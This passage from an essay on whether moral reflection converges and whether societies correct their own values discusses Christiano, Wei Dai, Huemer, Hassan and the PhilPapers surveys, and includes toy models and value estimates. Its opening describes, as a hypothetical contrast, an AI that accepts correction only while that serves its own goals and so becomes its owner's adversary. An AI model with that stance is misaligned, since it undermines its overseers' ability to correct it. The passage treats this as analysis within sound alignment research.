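The valley exists because of the AI's attitude to correction. Christiano contrasts this AI with one that has its own long-term goals and accepts correction only because it serves them. If those goals differ even slightly from the owner's, the AI and its owner become adversaries. People can have either attitude too. A church might permit debate because it wants to know whether its doctrine is true, or because it expects to win converts. If it wants converts, it has a reason to end the debate once it starts losing members.

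*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the idea as an abstract account of how engineers improve a design by testing it to find problems, working out the causes and designing fixes. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows what may be missing in ethics, where people can't agree on a test that would reveal the problem.

Wei Dai pointed out in 2022 that Christiano's argument leaves out the owner. An AI that faithfully follows a person's values will also follow that person's mistakes. We could expect the person and the AI together to reach correct values only if there were also a broad basin around those, and Dai's question, which is the title of his essay, is whether there is *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*

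He lists several ways people's present values may be distorted. People may give too much weight to a current religion or ideology. They may have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, punish those who disagree, admire certainty more than doubt, or choose advisers who flatter them. They may also be too careless about new experiences, or changes to their own minds, whose effects nobody knows. Reflection might correct an excessive attachment to one ideology. Contempt for opposing arguments is more dangerous because it weakens people's ability to correct their errors, including the contempt itself.

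One reply to Dai was that the basin is probably very narrow in some directions and very wide in others. People are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of learning than about particular moral questions, and someone with good enough principles can use them to find faults in their other views. The process would succeed if it removed mistakes faster than it introduced them. Dai asked in response how likely humanity is to be that careful. By his generous estimate, the equivalent of three people were working full-time on AI risk as it relates to how to reason about philosophy or to people's preferences about their own preferences.

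Another commenter suggested that there could be several lakes, or stable outcomes. People and a helpful AI would keep influencing each other for generations while fashions changed as they always have, so the commenter thought it would be astonishing if only one stable outcome were possible. In one outcome, people might live contentedly with electrodes stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. The commenter proposed discounting the values of people whose minds have changed so much that they could no longer survive as hunter-gatherers. This would exclude the people with electrodes, but it tests survival skills rather than values. It would probably also exclude Bentham, and it would still count the values of capable hunters who enslaved their neighbours.

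### A threshold

A simple rule can illustrate how a process might correct itself from some starting points and not from others. Let *q* be the quality of a society's environment for reflection, from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. Suppose that at each step it changes by:

*q*(1 − *q*)(*q* − 0.4)

The last factor determines the direction of change. It is positive above 0.4, so people repair faults faster than new ones appear, and it is negative below 0.4. The other two factors make the changes small near either end of the range. A society that starts at 0.45 rises by about 0.012 in the first step, and one that starts at 0.35 falls by about 0.011.

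| Steps | Starting at 0.45 | Starting at 0.40 | Starting at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.40 | under 0.01 |

Under this rule, whether the environment is benign enough depends on which side of the 0.4 threshold a society starts. A society that starts above it needs only more time to fix everything else, while more time harms one that starts below. People near the threshold would also find it hard to tell which way they were going, because a society that began at 0.401 would have reached only about 0.41 after ten steps.

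None of this is evidence that a real threshold exists, because we built the number 0.4 into the rule. If we replace the last factor with 0.1, any society that starts above 0 will improve until it approaches 1. If we replace it with (0.7 − *q*), every society between 0 and 1 ends up at 0.7, including those that started higher. People in a society that follows this last rule could look back on centuries of steady improvement and be unable to improve further. We would need evidence about actual societies to choose between these rules.

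A single number also leaves out Dai's worry about different kinds of distortion. A society might be well above the threshold for honesty and well below the one for concern about animals, and success in one might not compensate for failure in the other. If there were ten such thresholds, and a society had an independent 90 per cent chance of being above each, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of being above them all.

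### Moral progress as evidence

Societies seem to have corrected their own values during at least one long period of history. Over the past few centuries, societies on every continent have turned against slavery, torture and conquest, and given the vote to people they used to exclude. They did this while they were poor, violent and full of propaganda by today's standards.

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that the world has been moving towards liberalism for thousands of years, and faster in the past two centuries, and that moral truth best explains this trend. By liberalism he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing unjustified coercion and violence. He thinks people can grasp some moral truths by reason, much as they grasp truths of mathematics, and do so more often as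 they overcome their biases. On this view, slavery ended because it was unjust and people came to see that it was.

Huemer mainly argues that the alternatives require too many coincidences. Attitudes to slavery, torture, execution, democracy and colonies all changed in the same direction, in many countries, within a fairly short period. The economy might explain the end of slavery in one country, and a war might explain votes for women in another, but if each change had its own local cause, their shared direction would be a coincidence. He also thinks culture alone can't explain the trend, because we would still need to know why culture moved that way.

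Forethought gives several other explanations. One is that liberal values may have spread in a single wave, which could easily have carried different values. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, today's values might be much more authoritarian, and if China had industrialised first, they might be less individualistic. This would explain why so many countries changed together, even if none of them discovered anything.

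Economic conditions may also favour liberal values, either because such values help industrial societies grow or because, as Inglehart's surveys suggest, security makes people more tolerant. If so, Forethought points out, the trend might stop in an economy where human labour had lost its value. Globalisation gives countries another reason to agree, since those with similar values find it easier to trade and avoid war.

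Judging the past by present values can also mislead us, because whatever people believe today, they will tend to think that earlier beliefs improved as they became more like today's. Suppose a society's view moves one unit left or right at random at each step. Its view 400 steps ago was typically about 20 units from its present one, and its view 100 steps ago only about ten. People who took their present view to be correct would see their ancestors gradually approaching the truth, even though the changes were random.

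The best part of Huemer's case is that different societies moved in the same direction, which a random walk doesn't explain. But these societies were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests.

People may also overlook changes for the worse. Forethought gives the example of total utilitarians, who think that adding happy people makes the world better. If American women had kept having at least four children on average, the US population would now be over a billion, and a total utilitarian may regard the missing people as an enormous loss. Many others would call smaller families progress, particularly for women. Huemer could accept that some values got worse and still hold that values are moving towards the truth overall, but he would need to choose which changes to count without just picking the ones liberals like.

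### Agreement without good reasons

Smith's early case for convergence also relied on history, since he thought moral argument had often ended in agreement. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, replies that people can come to agree for "arational" reasons, meaning causes other than rational debate about what is true. Even agreement reached through argument can be arational, because a speaker may win by being eloquent or because her listeners find her attractive. In one experiment Hassan cites, young men were more likely to accept an unfair division of money when an attractive woman proposed it.

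Listeners may also be afraid to stand out. In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary point of light in a dark room and asked how far it moved. Their estimates differed widely at first but converged when people gave them aloud in a group.

People can also come to agree without argument. People around the world increasingly wear the same brands of shoes, but nobody thinks this shows that those brands are the correct ones. A community may care more about having shared rules than about what the rules are, as a football team needs its players to wear the same colour but may not care which. Rulers can also reward agreement. Hassan mentions the special tax on non-Muslims in early Islamic states, and Scandinavian nobles who had political and financial reasons to become Christians. The converts' descendants grew up with the new beliefs and could hold them sincerely.

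Scientists conform too, but Hassan thinks agreement in science is better evidence because scientists usually agree about what would settle a dispute. For decades most researchers believed bacteria could not live in the stomach, but they had a shared way to find out they were wrong. People who disagree about morality use thought experiments, analogies and appeals to sympathy, and they also disagree about how much each proves.

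Huemer's supporters can answer that local pressures would not have pushed everyone in the same direction. Hassan replies with a broader explanation from Friedrich Nietzsche, who traced the value of equality to weak people's resentment of strong ones. Most people in any hierarchy have little power, so a morality that restrains the powerful protects the majority and will tend to spread. The explanation also accounts for the trend's direction, because people would keep finding new areas of life in which equality protects them. Hassan doesn't claim that Nietzsche was right, but he concludes that anyone who uses convergence as evidence must show from the historical record that people agreed because of good arguments. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, goes further and argues that anti-realism explains the record better than Huemer's view does.

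Huemer thinks that if disagreement counts against moral realism, as his opponents claim, then agreement must count in favour of it. Hassan rejects this symmetry, but on the usual account of evidence Huemer is right about the direction. If disagreement is less likely when realism is true, then agreement is more likely. The two can still differ greatly in strength, and agreement is weaker evidence for realism when other explanations for it are better. Suppose that societies had a 95 per cent chance of converging if realism is true, and an 80 per cent chance if it is false, because of trade, conquest and conformity. Convergence would then multiply the odds of realism by only about 1.2, while a failure to converge would divide them by four.

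We can compare these explanations by looking at how people treat groups with no power. If equality spread because it protected most of the people who adopted it, people should care less about groups that can't join the majority or threaten it. They should care about these groups too if they were learning what is right. The evidence about animals is mixed, because campaigns on their behalf have grown along with factory farming. Forethought mentions a harder case that may arise in future, in which people create digital minds that willingly serve them and never complain. This could be wrong even if the minds enjoyed it.

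History therefore gives the self-correction argument some support. Britain's campaign against slavery shows that people can correct a grave moral fault while many other faults remain. But even if every liberal reform was an improvement, we would still need to know what caused the reforms and whether the same causes could correct errors that nobody has a strong interest in exposing.

### Philosophy as a test case

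Academic philosophers work in fairly good conditions. Many have secure jobs and can publish unpopular views, and their colleagues gain status by finding their mistakes. If fairly good conditions led careful people to the truth, philosophers should by now agree about more than they do.

David Bourget and David Chalmers tested this with the PhilPapers surveys. In 2009 they received answers from 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and in 2020 from 1,785 philosophers in a larger, more international group. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each view. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results, and virtue ethicists start from what good character is.

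| Question | View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there moral facts? | Moral realism | 56% | 62% |
| | Moral anti-realism | 28% | 26% |
| Which general theory of ethics? | Consequentialism | 24% | 31% |
| | Deontology | 26% | 32% |
| | Virtue ethics | 18% | 37% |
| Divert the trolley to kill one and save five? | Yes | 68% | 63% |
| | No | 8% | 13% |

The 2020 figures for the general theories are higher partly because they include people who chose more than one. In 2009, 32 per cent gave another answer, such as a mixture of theories or no opinion. If exactly one answer is correct, at most about a third of these philosophers gave it.

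Chalmers discussed the 2009 results in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015). He concluded that philosophers as a group have not converged much on the true answers to the big questions, at least compared with scientists. They have made other kinds of progress, such as refuting particular arguments and working out what each theory implies. But a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject one of the premises without giving up much else, so new arguments tend to lead to more sophisticated disagreement.

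The surveys may make philosophy look worse than it is. When philosophers learn how to answer a question, it often becomes part of another subject, such as physics or psychology, leaving philosophy with the hard ones. Moral questions that nearly everyone has settled, such as whether slavery is wrong, don't appear in the surveys. In 2020, 82 per cent of respondents thought a typical first-trimester abortion was permissible, and 75 per cent opposed capital punishment. Good arguments might explain these majorities, but so might the politics of universities. An idealising subjectivist could add that philosophers with different starting values may all have reached the right values for themselves.

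Philosophers may also need more time. Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by noting that very few people had made non-religious ethics their life's work, and that the subject was still young. The eleven years between the surveys are too short to measure how fast philosophers converge. But they have discussed some of the surveys' other questions, such as free will, for over two thousand years and still disagree.

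People with different starting values and ways of reflecting could move apart even after correcting all their factual errors and all the reasoning mistakes they would admit to once someone pointed them out. Forethought accepts that much cleverer reasoners would make fewer of both. Such reasoners might also quickly settle philosophical questions that we can't, if humans are just bad at philosophy. Forethought quotes Nick Bostrom, who compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. But many people might prefer advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now.

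Dai's experience supports the view that the questions are hard. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes moving from probability theory to decision theory and then to metaphilosophy, because each subject raised problems that seemed to belong to the next. He and others made some progress on the first two but solved neither. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he judges from the record of metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics that solving metaphilosophy may take several decades or more. A commenter on the 2023 essay objected that humans are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning, and said that running a company had taught him more about his values than reading and thinking could have. Dai asked him which philosophical questions this kind of work would clarify. It could plausibly help people notice when they are fooling themselves, but it is less clear how it would tell them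 whether to become consequentialists.

Continuing disagreement among philosophers is evidence against the idea that moderately good conditions produce agreement within a few generations. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen over thousands of years, and agreement may require conditions to pass a threshold that even universities have not reached.

### What depends on the answer

If flawed environments correct themselves, a society could concentrate on surviving and leave moral philosophy to its descendants. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, gives a reason to doubt that this is safe. He thinks a good long-term future requires correct answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard, and that advanced AI may force the issue before they have them. He lists five ways in which things could still go well:

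1. People solve the important problems in advance and build the answers into AI.
2. They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that into AI.
3. AI learns to do philosophy from people, or consults simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress before settling space, and holds a long reflection.
5. AI systems obey their users, enough of whom care about philosophy, and keep those users safe and in possession of a fair share of resources until they find the answers.

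Dai thinks something would probably go wrong with each. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of working, and people could try them all, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But the chances are probably not independent, because several would fail together if philosophy is very hard or competition too intense.

One commenter called the list an argument from lack of imagination, since there might be approaches nobody has thought of. Dai replied that repeated failure to find an easy approach is still some evidence that a problem is hard. Another commenter asked whether people need to solve these problems fully, or only well enough for a pretty good future. Dai conceded a significant chance that solving them well enough isn't very hard, but he didn't want to rely on luck when so much was at stake.

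The AI researcher Rohin Shah was most hopeful about the fifth route, a version of the self-correction argument. He expected people who care about philosophy to worry about corrupting their own values and to tell their AI systems to be careful. Dai answered that people can want to be careful without knowing how. An AI that is unsure what would corrupt its user might have to ask, and the question could corrupt the user. Shah suggested that the AI could postpone risky questions while it and the user worked out a theory of corruption. That would help if they could recognise risky questions before they had the theory, and if competitors gave them time to finish it.

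William MacAskill's estimates of the future's value show how much can depend on such arguments. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he thought that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. According to Forethought, he raised this to nearly 10 per cent after hearing some of the arguments in the essay he later wrote with Moorhouse, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after studying them further. He revised his estimates because he changed his mind about how people with different values might bring about a good future, not because he had observed anything new about it.

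Much of the hope in that essay comes from trade between people who still disagree. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, and a few want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group might get nearly everything it wanted. Correct values would then need to attract only some people, as long as those people kept enough power to bargain. Trade would fail if a few people held all the power and none of them had correct values, or if some groups threatened to create things that others regard as terrible. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Dai and Moorhouse discuss the related question of whether good institutions could be enough without agreement.

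The estimates also affect what people should work on. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving future is worth on average 10 per cent of the best possible one. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise that to 10 per cent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent. If self-correction made surviving futures worth 90 per cent on average, the expected value would start at 72 per cent. Eliminating the risk of extinction would then raise it to 90 per cent and perfecting surviving futures would raise it only to 80 per cent, so preventing extinction would be the higher priority.

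Forethought considers three possibilities for how widely reasoners would converge under good conditions: almost none would converge, humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, or many beings of all these kinds would converge. It finds convergence among humans alone less plausible than people usually assume, because shared human preferences seem too vague to determine exactly what the best future is, and anything in the world strong enough to draw all humans to one answer would probably draw other beings too.

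Forethought recommends acting mostly as if broad convergence were possible, because people could then achieve more. If nobody converges, a person with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it a hundredfold would still gain only about a millionth of what complete control would achieve by their own standards. If many beings converge and a surviving future is worth 10 per cent of the best one, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would gain as much, and Forethought thinks a person who devoted their life to the problem could do better than that. This is a reason to act as if broad convergence were possible, but it isn't evidence that it is.
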